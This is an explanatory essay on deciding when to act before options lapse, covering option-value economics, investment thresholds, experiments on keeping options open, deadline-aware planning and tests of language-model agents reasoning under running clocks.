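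The bar for the interview results now rises for most of the period, then drops steeply just before the end to about 65 per cent. It rises because the fact that nobody else has hired the candidate becomes a worse sign over time, and the interview results must be better to offset it. At the end, an estimate of 65 per cent from the interviews alone falls to 50 per cent once the company takes that sign into account. Campbell and colleagues prove that the bar for this complete estimate never rises during a hiring period of fixed length, as long as neither the rate at which weak candidates leave nor the amount by which the rate for strong candidates exceeds it shrinks over time. The company should therefore accept a lower overall estimate as the end approaches, even though it may have to demand better interview results.

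### Several options with different deadlines

An agent with several open options also has to decide which to deal with first. Suppose a freelancer is offered two jobs that each take a day. One pays £110 and will still be available tomorrow, while the other pays £100 and must start today. Doing the £100 job first earns £210 in total, while doing the £110 job first earns only £110 because the other job will be gone by tomorrow.

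Xu, Ghuge and Perez-Salazar (2024) study the general problem in *Sequential Selection with Expirations*. Each option has a known value but takes an uncertain amount of time to evaluate, and the others may expire in the meantime. They calculate the best achievable value, V(t, R), recursively, where R is the set of options still available. With 20 options there are more than a million possible sets, and the agent needs a value for each of them at every point in time, so the exact calculation is infeasible for large problems. Options can also lapse while the agent is calculating.

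If the evaluation times are independent and follow the same distribution, always taking the most valuable option available still earns, on average, at least half of what the best possible policy would. The freelancer's mistake comes close to this worst case. The rule can do much worse when some options take far longer than others. A freelancer who takes a month-long job because it pays slightly more than any other may miss 29 one-day jobs. For such cases, Xu and colleagues give a more elaborate method that guarantees just under a third of the best policy's expected value.

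An agent can also simplify the problem by separating the options that are about to lapse from those that will last. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems in which information improves at each stage while options expire. The information gain is the benefit of choosing a lasting option after the next piece of news instead of before it, with the action delayed in both cases. The delay cost is an upper limit on what the agent loses by carrying out a lasting option at the next stage instead of now. If the delay cost is no greater than the information gain, the agent can leave the lasting options until the news arrives and choose now between taking an expiring option and moving on to the next stage.

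Liu and colleagues give the example of a business that orders stock on Monday and Thursday. A cheap supplier takes orders only on Monday, before an improved sales forecast arrives. A more expensive supplier takes orders on both days and charges the same price on each. All the goods arrive the following Monday. The business loses nothing by waiting until Thursday to order from the expensive supplier, so on Monday it only has to decide how much to buy from the cheap one. They then added a surcharge for late orders and reduced the cheap supplier's capacity. Once the surcharge was above about 0.54 per unit, it was sometimes better to order from the expensive supplier on Monday, before the forecast.

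They also trained AI agents on the task. When late orders carried no surcharge, agents that had to wait until Thursday to place the more expensive orders did better than agents that could place any order on Monday. The restricted agents still did better at a surcharge of 1, even though the restriction now ruled out some of the best orders. Liu and colleagues suggest that having fewer choices made it easier to learn a good policy in the training time available. At higher surcharges, the restricted agents did worse.

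### What the agent has to supply

These calculations all need lapse rates, which the model cannot provide. Frazier and Yu assume that the agent knows the distribution of the deadline, and Xu and colleagues assume that it knows how long each option is likely to last. A house buyer knows much less. The UK government's figures for failed sales and average completion times imply a lapse rate of a little over 2 per cent a week, if the rate is constant. If that were the right rate, waiting for the survey would be worth about 55, and the buyer should certainly wait. But the figures include sales in which the buyer withdrew, and they do not show whether sound houses are lost more often than unsound ones. They also average over quiet and busy markets.

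The buyer only needs to judge whether a sound house like this one has a better than 47 per cent chance of selling within the week, which doesn't require an exact rate. In a quiet market, the chance is clearly lower than that. If three other people have asked for a second viewing, the buyer may be unable to tell and would then have to guess.

The agent also has to supply the list of options. In the model of Liu and colleagues, options can drop off the list, but none can be added. The Bellman equation above allows O′ to include new options, such as a better house that comes up for sale next week, but the agent still has to think of that possibility and give it a probability.

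Suppose the buyer facing the 50 per cent lapse rate for sound houses learns that the seller would agree to a week's exclusivity. If the agreement is certain to hold, waiting becomes worth 56 before the seller's fee, compared with 28 for buying now, so the buyer should pay up to 28 for it. The model can produce this price only if exclusivity is listed as an option. A buyer who has never heard of such agreements would do the same calculation correctly without that option and buy the house without a survey.

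## How the value of an open option falls over time

An exclusivity agreement is worth money to the house buyer because it keeps the purchase open until the survey arrives. Economists measure the value of keeping an option open in two ways that are easy to confuse.

### Two measures of the value of waiting

The quasi-option value is what an agent gains from learning, given that it has already postponed an irreversible act. It comes from work on conservation by Arrow, Fisher and Henry. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is what the agent gains from being able to postpone the act, instead of having to choose now or never. Only the Dixit-Pindyck value accounts for what the agent gives up by waiting.

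*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) considers a project that an agent can start this year or next. The project costs 1 and cannot be undone. It pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, and the agent will find out which before next year's choice. Starting now is worth ½ × 4 − 1 = 1. Next year's costs and benefits count for less, so the agent multiplies them by a discount factor, d, which is less than 1. If the agent waited without learning the payoff, the project would be worth d. Because the agent does learn the payoff, it goes ahead only if the project will pay 4, so waiting is worth ½ × (4 − 1) × d = 1.5d.

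The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, which is 0.5d. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 1.5d − 1, or zero if that is negative, since nobody forces the agent to wait. Two discount factors give different advice:

| | d = 0.9 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wait without learning | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Wait and learn | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.45 | 0.30 |
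| Dixit-Pindyck value | 0.35 | 0 |

When d is 0.6, the agent should start now, although the quasi-option value is still 0.30. Learning would help an agent that waited, but not enough to make up for the delay. The break-even point is a discount factor of two-thirds. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value is therefore a sufficient reason to wait, while a positive quasi-option value is not. An agent that uses the quasi-option value has to add what the project would be worth next year without any learning (Traeger's "simple option value") and compare the total with the value of starting now.

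If the good payoff is 2 instead of 4, both measures equal 0.5d. Without learning, the project is then worth nothing in either year, so the whole benefit of waiting comes from learning. If the good payoff is only 1.5, both measures equal 0.25d. Starting now would then lose 0.25 on average, but neither measure counts avoiding that loss as a benefit of waiting, because the agent could also avoid it by rejecting the project outright.

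The gap is easier to see in a business example from *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 now, and from next year they will sell for either 100 or 300 for ever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth 600. Waiting a year is worth 545 if the firm must commit without knowing the new price, and 773 if it can see the price first. The quasi-option value is 227 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 173. They differ by the roughly 55 that the firm loses by building a year late.

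The terminology is also confusing because the same quantity can have two names. In *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, the preferred definition of quasi-option value is the expected gain from waiting over the better of acting now and never acting. Whenever waiting is the best choice, this equals the Dixit-Pindyck value.

### How options lose value

Both measures so far assume that the option will still be open next year. Suppose that d is 0.9 and that the project paying 4 or nothing may lapse before then. Waiting is then worth 1.35 times the chance that the option survives, so the agent should start now if the chance of a lapse is above about 26 per cent. The quasi-option value stays above zero unless the option is certain to lapse.

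When an option has a fixed expiry date, as patents and mineral leases do, an agent should become less demanding as the date approaches. On the last day a firm can no longer wait, so it should invest in any project worth more than its cost, according to *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982). It may have been right to reject the same project a year earlier.

The deadline may also apply to finishing the work. Rötzer (2015), in *Now Or Never*, models a firm that is paid for a research project only if it completes the work by a set date. The firm can work at full speed, spend a smaller amount to keep the project alive while it learns more about the remaining cost, or abandon it. Under certain conditions, the firm becomes more willing to pay for active work as the date approaches. This is a sensible last attempt to earn the payment, though it can look like a refusal to write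 off past spending.

Some options have no fixed expiry date but can lapse at random. If the lapse rate, λ, is constant, the probability that an option is still open after time t is e^(−λt). At a rate of 10 per cent a week, the probability is about 90 per cent after one week, 67 per cent after four and 37 per cent after ten. It reaches one half after ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or about 6.9 weeks. If the option would be worth 100 whenever the agent took it, a plan to take it in 6.9 weeks has an expected value of 50 today.

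This loss is hard to see from the option itself. An agent that returns after seven weeks finds the option either gone or still worth 100. If it is still open, it will last another ten weeks on average, as it would have at the start. The agent may then conclude that the delay was harmless, even though it ran a 50 per cent risk of losing the option.

When an option can lapse for several independent reasons, their lapse rates add. If the option to buy a house lapses at a rate of 10 per cent a week because of other buyers and 5 per cent a week because the seller may change their mind, the total rate is 15 per cent a week, and a plan to buy later loses half its value in about 4.6 weeks.

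Competitors are harder to model because they respond to what the agent does. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two simple approaches. A firm can treat rivals that it expects to enter the market as a steady cost of waiting, or treat their entry as a random event that suddenly makes its own project less profitable. Both approaches give the firm a reason to invest earlier, but neither explains why rivals enter when they do. Economists explain that timing with game theory, in which each firm takes account of the other's likely response. Competition can also delay investment, because two firms may both hold back if each expects the other to follow it immediately.

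An option can also stay open while its payoff shrinks, which is a form of drift. A shop can still order winter coats in February, but it will not sell many. McDonald and Siegel calculate the value of the right to invest later in a project that is currently worth what it costs. In one case, the right is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost if the firm expects the project's value to stay level, and about 6 cents if it expects the value to fall by 5 per cent a year.

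Waiting can be pointless even if the option keeps all its value, because the news may come too late to use. If Traeger's agent learned the project's payoff only after next year's choice, the quasi-option value would be zero. Waiting would then be worth d, which is always less than the 1 the agent could get by starting now. News also comes too late if the option is still open but the agent no longer has time to carry it out. If a report takes seven weeks and the option lapses at a rate of 10 per cent a week, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the option will be gone before the report arrives.

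### How a lapse rate changes the investment rule

McDonald and Siegel show that a firm that can wait should usually invest only if a project is worth more than it costs, whereas business students learn to invest if it is worth at least what it costs. The firm should require more because investing gives up the opportunity to see how the project's value develops. They also use their model to show how much less the firm should require when that opportunity may lapse.

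Let X be what the project would be worth if the firm started it today, and I what it would cost. X rises and falls unpredictably. Its expected growth rate is α, and its volatility, σ, is roughly the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The firm discounts future gains at a rate of ρ a year, and the lapse rate is λ a year. The firm chooses a threshold, X*, and invests as soon as X reaches it. While X is below the threshold, this plan is worth

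(X* − I) × (X/X*)^β

The first factor is the profit the firm makes when it invests. The second reduces that profit to allow for the time X may take to reach the threshold, and for the chance that it never does or that the option lapses first. The exponent β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ + λ

The left side is the average growth rate of a quantity proportional to X^β, such as the value of the plan. The right side contains discounting and the risk of a lapse. An unused option brings in no income, so while it remains open its value has to grow fast enough to make up for both.

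A higher threshold brings a larger profit but takes longer to reach. To find the best one, the firm sets the derivative of the plan's value with respect to X* equal to zero, which gives

X* = I × β/(β − 1)

The base case in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* has a volatility of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.04. With no growth and no risk of a lapse, the equation for β becomes 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04. Hence β(β − 1) = 2 and β = 2, so the threshold is 2/(2 − 1) = 2 times the cost. If a project is worth 1.9 times its cost, the firm should wait for it to improve before investing.

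With a lapse rate of 0.08, the right side becomes 0.12. Then β(β − 1) = 6, so β = 3 and the threshold falls to 3/2 = 1.5 times the cost. McDonald and Siegel model a lapse as a sudden fall in the project's value to zero, and show that the risk of a lapse has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

If the project's current value equals its cost, this lapse rate lowers the value of the option from 25 per cent of the cost to about 15 per cent. If the firm ignored the risk of lapse and still waited until the project was worth twice its cost, the option would be worth 12.5 per cent of the cost.

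A lapse rate of 0.08 a year is low, since it gives an option an even chance of lasting almost nine years. The earlier rate of 10 per cent a week amounts to 5.2 a year, which lowers the threshold to about 1.06 times the cost and makes the ordinary rule nearly right.

A lapse rate can also give a firm a reason to invest when it would otherwise wait forever. If the project's value grows by 5 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent, a firm whose option could never lapse would always gain by waiting longer. A firm whose option has a lapse rate of 0.08 should invest once the project is worth about 2.2 times its cost.

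Greater uncertainty, by contrast, raises the threshold. With no growth, increasing volatility from 0.2 to 0.3 raises it from 2 to about 2.8 if there is no risk of lapse, and from 1.5 to about 1.8 if the lapse rate is 0.08. A firm that waits benefits from large rises in the project's value, but a large fall hurts it no more than a small one because it can decline to invest after either.

These thresholds hold only if the rates stay constant and lapses are unrelated to X. If good projects lapse faster than bad ones, a firm that uses the average lapse rate will set its threshold too high.

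### When waiting is irreversible too

The investment rule supports the conservation argument for delaying an irreversible act whose results are uncertain. McDonald and Siegel apply it to a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. The canal would damage the ecology beyond repair, so they conclude that its benefits should exceed its costs by some margin before construction begins.

The margin may be small in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified conserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered much less than more conventional valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

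The argument also assumes that deferring is reversible. A government that puts off a canal can still build it next year, but if it puts off reducing pollution, it may be unable to remove what accumulates in the meantime. In that case, reducing pollution early has a lasting benefit that the government cannot obtain later.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines the conflict between two kinds of irreversibility. A stock externality is a harm to others caused by something that builds up, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. A society that expects to learn more about the harm may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent. It may also want to spend less on pollution controls today, in case the equipment proves unnecessary and it cannot recover the money.

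Which consideration should prevail depends on the amounts at stake. Suppose a town can fit a filter to a factory that discharges waste into a lake. The filter costs 10 and has no other use. The waste is harmful with probability p, and if it is, the harm is serious enough that the town will certainly want the filter. A study will show within a year whether the waste is harmful, but if it is, a year of unfiltered discharge will do permanent damage worth x.

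Fitting the filter now costs 10. Waiting costs nothing if the waste is harmless and 10 + x if it is harmful. Ignoring discounting, the town should wait if p(10 + x) is less than 10, which is the same as

px < 10(1 − p)

The left side is the expected permanent damage from waiting, and the right side is the expected saving from not buying a useless filter. If the waste has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, the town should wait only if a year's damage would be less than 10. If the chance is 20 per cent, the limit is 40.

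If the town could later clean the lake for 3, the damage from waiting would be at most 3, and at even odds the town should wait for the study. If the lake could not recover and the study took three years, damage of 4 a year would total 12, and the town should fit the filter now. Waiting is therefore better when the news will come soon, later repair is cheap and early action might waste a lot of money. Acting now is better when the damage is permanent and likely, or will build up before the news arrives.

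The OECD chapter makes the same point about climate policy. Delay may save money that a government could not recover, but any warming continues in the meantime, so a decision tree has to include both. Sunk investment does not always count against early action. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2019) models investment in polluting infrastructure such as coal-fired power stations. In the model, a policy to reduce emissions discourages this investment, which makes the short-term cuts in emissions larger. If a government waits, firms may build more power stations and want to keep using them.

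*Real options theory applied to decision making in health care* (Driffield, 2003) models watchful waiting as an option to defer treatment. During watchful waiting, doctors monitor a condition before deciding whether to treat it. One case study concerns abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery. Surgery is risky and irreversible, but an aneurysm can also burst, which is usually fatal. Monitoring makes sense while the aneurysm is unlikely to burst before the next scan and that scan would reveal a problem in time to operate, but not once the aneurysm has begun to leak.

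### Paying to keep unwanted options

People can also care too much about losing options. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) tested this with a computer game in which players had a limited number of clicks and moved between three rooms by clicking on doors. Each click inside a room earned a small random sum of money, but clicking on a door earned nothing. For some players, all three doors stayed available. For the others, a door shrank each time they clicked elsewhere and vanished permanently after 15 such clicks, but a single click on it before then restored it to full size.

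In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and every room paid 3 cents a click on average. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, against 7.5 for the others. They earned 14 per cent less than they would have by staying in one room, while the other group earned 8 per cent less. These losses alone do not show that anyone played badly, because the players had to explore to learn that the rooms paid the same.

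The second experiment therefore gave some of its 105 players a practice round and told others that the three averages were equal. Both groups switched less than players with no prior information, but the threat of vanishing doors still made a similar difference. Players facing that threat were also more likely to enter a room, click once and go straight back, which used three clicks to get one more observation.

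In a third experiment, with 86 players, those charged 3 cents per switch switched 6.7 times on average, compared with 10.8 times for those who paid nothing. The charge did not clearly change how much the threat of losing doors increased switching. Across both groups, players switched 13.3 times on average when doors could vanish and 5.4 times when they could not. Shin and Ariely write that the charge doubled the cost of switching, but the payoffs they list for this experiment average 10 cents a click, so the increase was closer to 30 per cent.

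Players may have been protecting their freedom to choose later, or they may have disliked seeing a door disappear. To separate these explanations, a fourth experiment let some of its 91 players bring back a vanished door. For one group this took only the click that any switch required, so they lost no flexibility when a door vanished. They still switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 times when doors never vanished and 12.8 times when they vanished permanently. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss had more influence than a desire for flexibility. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of flexibility.

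*When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) reproduced the main result in an experiment that gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. People again switched more when doors could disappear, and having more doors did not make them more willing to give some up. They gave up more doors when some rooms paid clearly better than others. Players facing vanishing doors then kept one to three, compared with four to six when all the rooms paid the same on average. People may therefore hold on to options mainly when they cannot tell which are worth having.

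Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, found the effect again among 63 students, who played slot machines in the rooms of three imaginary casinos. In a casino said to have steady payoffs, players switched 5.5 times on average when the rooms stayed open and 8.9 times when unused rooms could close. The threat of closure had a larger effect in a casino said to pay less the longer a player stayed at one machine. Payoffs were steady in all three casinos, but keeping alternatives available made sense given what the players had heard.

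It is worth giving something up to keep an option open only if the agent might later want to use it, and only if what the agent gives up is worth less than that chance. A buyer who would turn down a house whatever the survey found should not pay for exclusivity, even if another buyer is about to make an offer.

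## Thinking time as waiting: planning while options expire

Thinking is a form of waiting that also gathers information, even though no news arrives from outside. A house buyer who has received the survey report may still need an evening with repair estimates and mortgage tables to work out what it means for the purchase, and a rival can make an offer that evening as easily as during the week of the survey.

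Standard decision theory has trouble with this kind of information. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's 1967 example of a person betting on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π. The person would therefore have to compute the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

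Lipman instead treats the answer to an unfinished calculation as something the agent is uncertain about. For example, an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number but cannot tell at a glance whether it is prime. If it thinks the chances are even, both options are worth $100 on average. If the agent tests the number first, it can take the bet when the number is not prime and the $100 when it is, for an average of $150. The test is worth doing if it costs less than $50.

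### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this idea a general form in 1991. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of computing. For a single computation c by an agent with beliefs b, it is

VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ U(a, b′)] − maxₐ U(a, b) − cost(c)

As in the model of waiting, U is the expected utility of an act, here a, and b′ stands for the updated beliefs. In the example, the value is 50 (150 − 100) minus the cost of the test. The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value, and stop thinking and act once no computation has a positive value.

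The formula assumes that the agent will act immediately after this one computation. The full definition, given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), also counts any further thinking that the first computation makes worthwhile. According to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), researchers often use the one-step version because the full value is usually too hard to calculate. Like the rule for weighing observations one at a time, the one-step version can make an agent stop too early, in this case before it begins a long calculation.

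A fixed charge for thinking, like a fee for computer time, is simple to account for. When options can lapse, the loss from thinking depends on what happens in the meantime. If both offers disappear with probability q during the test, testing first is worth 150(1 − q), and the agent should do it only if q is below one third. In the recursive equation for waiting, thinking improves the agent's beliefs, but the time and the set of open options change just as they would if the agent were idle.

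### Several unfinished plans and one clock

Many options also have a latest start time, the last moment at which the agent can begin and still succeed. If a train leaves at nine and the walk to the station takes fifteen minutes, the latest start time is a quarter to nine. An agent that wants a complete plan before setting out has to finish thinking by then.

Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, studied a computer planner that has several unfinished plans for reaching the same goal and can work on only one at a time. It does not know exactly how much thinking each plan needs or when each plan must start. It may not learn a plan's latest start time until the plan is finished, because the last step it works out may be the one that depends on catching a bus. The planner aims to maximise the chance of completing at least one plan in time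 to carry it out.

A planner that divides its time equally among plans can lose all of them. Suppose two plans each need five more minutes of thought, and both expire in six minutes. If the planner splits its time equally, it will have spent three minutes on each when they expire and finished neither. It could have finished either one with a minute to spare by working on that one alone. A survey of half the intended households still provides some information, but a half-finished plan for getting to the airport can't be carried out if it doesn't yet include a way to get there.

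Finding the best way to divide thinking time among plans is itself a hard problem. Suppose that all the plans expire at noon, and that each needs a known amount of thought and then has a small chance of working. Choosing which plans to finish is then much like packing a rucksack with the most valuable items that stay within a weight limit, with thinking time as the weight and the chance of success as the value. This packing problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Shperberg and colleagues use the similarity to prove that allocating planning time is NP-hard too, even when the planner knows every latest start time. *Trading Plan Cost for Timeliness in Situated Temporal Planning* (Shperberg and colleagues, 2020) shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard if plans also differ in cost, which computer scientists believe makes it harder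 still.

A timetable fixed in advance may not be best either, because the planner learns as it works. In one of the 2019 examples, a planner has four minutes to work on three plans. Plan A must be ready within two minutes, usually takes all of that time, and has a 50 per cent chance of working. Plan B needs two minutes and has a 50 per cent chance. Plan C needs three minutes and has a 60 per cent chance. The best fixed timetable is A and then B, which succeeds 75 per cent of the time. But A occasionally fails after only one minute, which leaves just enough time for C. A planner that switches to C in that case raises its chance of success to 75.5 per cent.

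The problem is easy if the latest start times are known and each extra minute on a plan adds less than the minute before, but planning rarely works that way. A planner usually makes no usable progress for some time, and then the chance of having a complete plan rises quite quickly. Shperberg and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb that gives the next slice of time to the plan with the largest gain per minute of thought, with an optional bonus for plans likely to expire early.

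This rule was compared with simpler ones on invented problems and on problems from a logistics contest for robots. On average, it found a timely plan 77 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always working on the most promising plan and 36 per cent for giving every plan equal turns. In one group of problems with 100 plans and known latest start times, the rule succeeded in practically every run, while equal turns succeeded in practically none.

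The rule did best when it gave the bonus no weight. An early expiry date is a poor guide to what the planner should work on first, because a plan may already be hopeless or may lose little from a short delay. Many of the same researchers later replaced the bonus with a direct estimate of the damage done by delay (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2021, *Situated Temporal Planning Using Deadline-aware Metareasoning*). They report that a working planner with the new rule matched or beat the best existing planners on problems where outside deadlines mattered.

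As Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, restate it, the new rule gives the next slice of time to the plan with the highest value of

G(now) − γ × G(later)

G(now) is the gain per minute if the planner works on the plan at once, and G(later) is the gain per minute if it first spends a slice of time on something else. The researchers choose the weight γ by experiment. If e minutes of thought give a plan a probability s of success, the gain per minute is −ln(1 − s)/e. The formula uses a logarithm because the planner fails only if every plan fails, so the probabilities of failure multiply and their logarithms add.

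In an invented example, two plans each need three minutes. The first has an 80 per cent chance of success if the planner starts on it now and 75 per cent if it starts in three minutes. The second has a 60 per cent chance if the planner starts now and no chance in three minutes. With γ set to 1, the first plan scores 0.536 − 0.462 = 0.074 and the second scores 0.305 − 0 = 0.305, so the planner should begin with the second. Working on the second plan and then the first gives a 90 per cent chance that at least one works. If the planner began with the first, the second would expire and the chance would be 80 per cent.

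### Starting before the plan is complete

All these rules assume that the agent needs a complete plan before it can act. Elboher and colleagues drop that assumption. In their main example, an agent has to reach terminal C of an airport within 30 minutes, by train or by taxi. Neither plan is complete:

| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | In 6 minutes | 2 minutes after the agent starts to call |
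| Journey | 22 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Unknown last step | None (80%) or a 10-minute bus ride (20%) | Payment taking 1 minute (50%) or 10 minutes (50%) |
| Planning still needed | 8 minutes | 4 minutes (50%) or 8 minutes (50%) |

If the agent must finish planning before it sets off, it can't catch the train, which leaves two minutes before the agent can finish. The taxi gets there in time only if payment is quick and the agent calls within seven minutes, which requires planning to take four minutes instead of eight. The chance that payment and planning are both quick is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

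An agent that can act while it plans does much better. It thinks about the taxi for four minutes. It has a 25 per cent chance of completing the plan in that time and finding that payment will be quick, in which case it calls the taxi and arrives. Otherwise it boards the train and works out the rest on the way. The train stops at the right terminal 80 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

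Most of the improvement comes from being willing to board without a complete plan. An agent that chose the train at once and never considered the taxi would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Thinking for four minutes raises this to 85 per cent and has no downside, because the train has not left yet. Elboher and colleagues prove that, when deadlines are known, some best policy always delays each action as long as possible without making the plan late. The agent should therefore think until the latest start time, then act even if it has not finished thinking.

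Starting one plan early can rule out another. Once the agent is on the train, it can no longer get a taxi in time. There is a 15 per cent chance that it boards and then finds that it needs the bus. In a third of those cases, payment would have been quick, and a taxi would have arrived in time if the agent had called one instead of boarding. Reversing the action may not help, because if the agent got off and travelled back, the taxi would be too late.

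Acting before a plan is complete makes errors of judgement more serious, because a wrong action may remove every chance of success, whereas pursuing a wrong line of thought wastes a little time. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, built a planner that could act before finishing its plan and found that its estimates of success could be badly wrong, especially early in the search. They therefore had it weigh the benefit of improving those estimates through further search before it acted. Their planner did better than one that always completed its plan first, but only when time was short.

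Some early actions rule out few later options. Coles and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cook dinner by a set time and puts water on to boil before deciding on the rest of the meal. Water takes a long time to boil, and many dinners need it. If the robot later chooses a dish that doesn't need boiling water, it has wasted a little fuel. Putting the only chicken in the oven would limit its later choices much more.

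### Learning how long to think

An agent that learns by trial and error can develop bad habits if the clock stops while it thinks during training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, measured this effect in a small simulated problem where each task had a deadline and a level of difficulty. Before acting, the learner chose one of five modes of thinking, from fast and unreliable to slow and accurate. They trained one learner with a clock that kept running while it thought, and another with a clock that stopped. They then tested both with the clock running, on single tasks and on chains of tasks in which time spent on one left less for the next.

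| Test | Clock in training | Success | Timed out | Used slowest mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | Running | 46.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| Single task | Stopped | 16.1% | 79.0% | 93.6% |
| Chain of tasks | Running | 50.1% | 3.7% | 15.9% |
| Chain of tasks | Stopped | 8.4% | 88.9% | 84.0% |

The learner trained with a stopped clock predictably did worse, since nothing in its training gave it a reason to think quickly. The experiment is more useful for showing that a simple learner can correct this mistake once it experiences the delay. The learner trained with a running clock still failed about half the tasks, nearly always because its answer was wrong rather than late.

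Li and colleagues also tested the value of being able to interrupt a task. A simulated agent patrolled a series of checkpoints while alarms went off elsewhere. It dealt with 90.9 per cent of the alarms when it could interrupt its current task at any moment, and 51.5 per cent when it had to finish the task before reconsidering.

In many situations, an agent must act while it thinks. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Finding the Time to Think*, using video games that continue while the agent plans. They call this setting variable-delay real-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Their agent combines a fast reflex policy, which can supply a move in about two milliseconds, with a slower planner, which finds better moves by simulating how the game might continue. A small network, called the gate,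 uses the state of the game to set how long the planner runs.

If the gate chooses four frames of planning, for example, the reflex policy makes the first three moves and the planner makes the fourth. The planner accounts for the first three by searching for a good move from the position they will lead to.

Muppidi and colleagues compared the gate with agents that always planned for the same length of time. The gate outscored the best fixed length in Pac-Man (2,370 to 2,149), Tetris (45.6 to 27.6) and Snake (16.54 to 14.91). The planner ran the same number of simulations per frame whatever the gate chose, so the gate gained by timing the planning well, not by planning more. An agent that chose lengths at random did worse than every fixed length.

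They also tested fast versions of the board games Hex and Go, in which the board doesn't change while a player thinks, but each player has a limited total thinking time. The gate's average result was 0.58 in Hex and 0.59 in Go, compared with 0.43 and 0.51 for the best fixed lengths. It mostly chose quick moves when the total time was short and spread its choices more evenly when it was long.

The gate planned for longer in more dangerous positions in Tetris, but for less time in Pac-Man. In Tetris, it usually reacted at once when the board was nearly empty and planned for longer when the board was crowded and a badly placed piece would do more harm. In Pac-Man, it reacted at once when a ghost was close and planned for longest when the ghosts were far away. A close ghost makes the next move important but leaves no time to improve it, so the benefit of thinking depends on both the stakes and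 the time available.

The trained agents performed about as well when the game and the planner ran on separate processors and the game kept running while the planner worked. However, the planner had a perfect simulator of each game, and Muppidi and colleagues chose the possible planning times by hand. An agent that misjudged what would happen during its delay would plan for a position that never arose.

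### Language models under a running clock

Language models have the same difficulty, because they often write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Most tests pause the environment until the model answers. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on three simple games that kept running while the model reasoned. If the model had not chosen a move when one was due, the game applied a default. The agent kept going in the same direction in a road-crossing game and in Snake, and stood still in a cooking game.

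Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces, so that the results wouldn't depend on computer speed. At the game's slowest setting, it advanced one step for every 32,000 tokens, and at the fastest, one step for every 4,000. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest setting and 0.05 at the fastest. In one typical failure, the agent was playing Snake and hit a wall because it followed a plan it had made for an earlier position.

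An agent that answered within every step acted on time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became more complicated. Wen and colleagues then ran two models side by side. One planned at length while the other chose each move, using whatever the planner had written so far. Together they scored 0.90 under the least time pressure and still scored 0.58 under the most. The second model could use an unfinished plan because even half of the planner's reasoning could reveal a trap ahead.

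Stronger models still had the problem in two tests from October 2026. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 50 tasks, including games and mock websites on which tickets sold out and auctions closed. With the clock running, the best model completed 44 per cent of the tasks, and no model completed more than 36 per cent on all three of its attempts. When the clock stopped while the models thought, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 per cent at a high reasoning setting. They completed 14 and 24 per cent, respectively, when it kept running.

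Slow servers could explain part of this fall, so Tang and colleagues also ran a clock that advanced by one second for every 64 tokens. At the high reasoning setting, the two models completed 30 and 34 per cent of the tasks. More reasoning helped all six models they compared when the clock was stopped. Under the token clock, it lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44 to 30 per cent but raised Kimi K3's from 24 to 36 per cent. Whether longer thinking helps therefore depends on the agent as well as the deadline.

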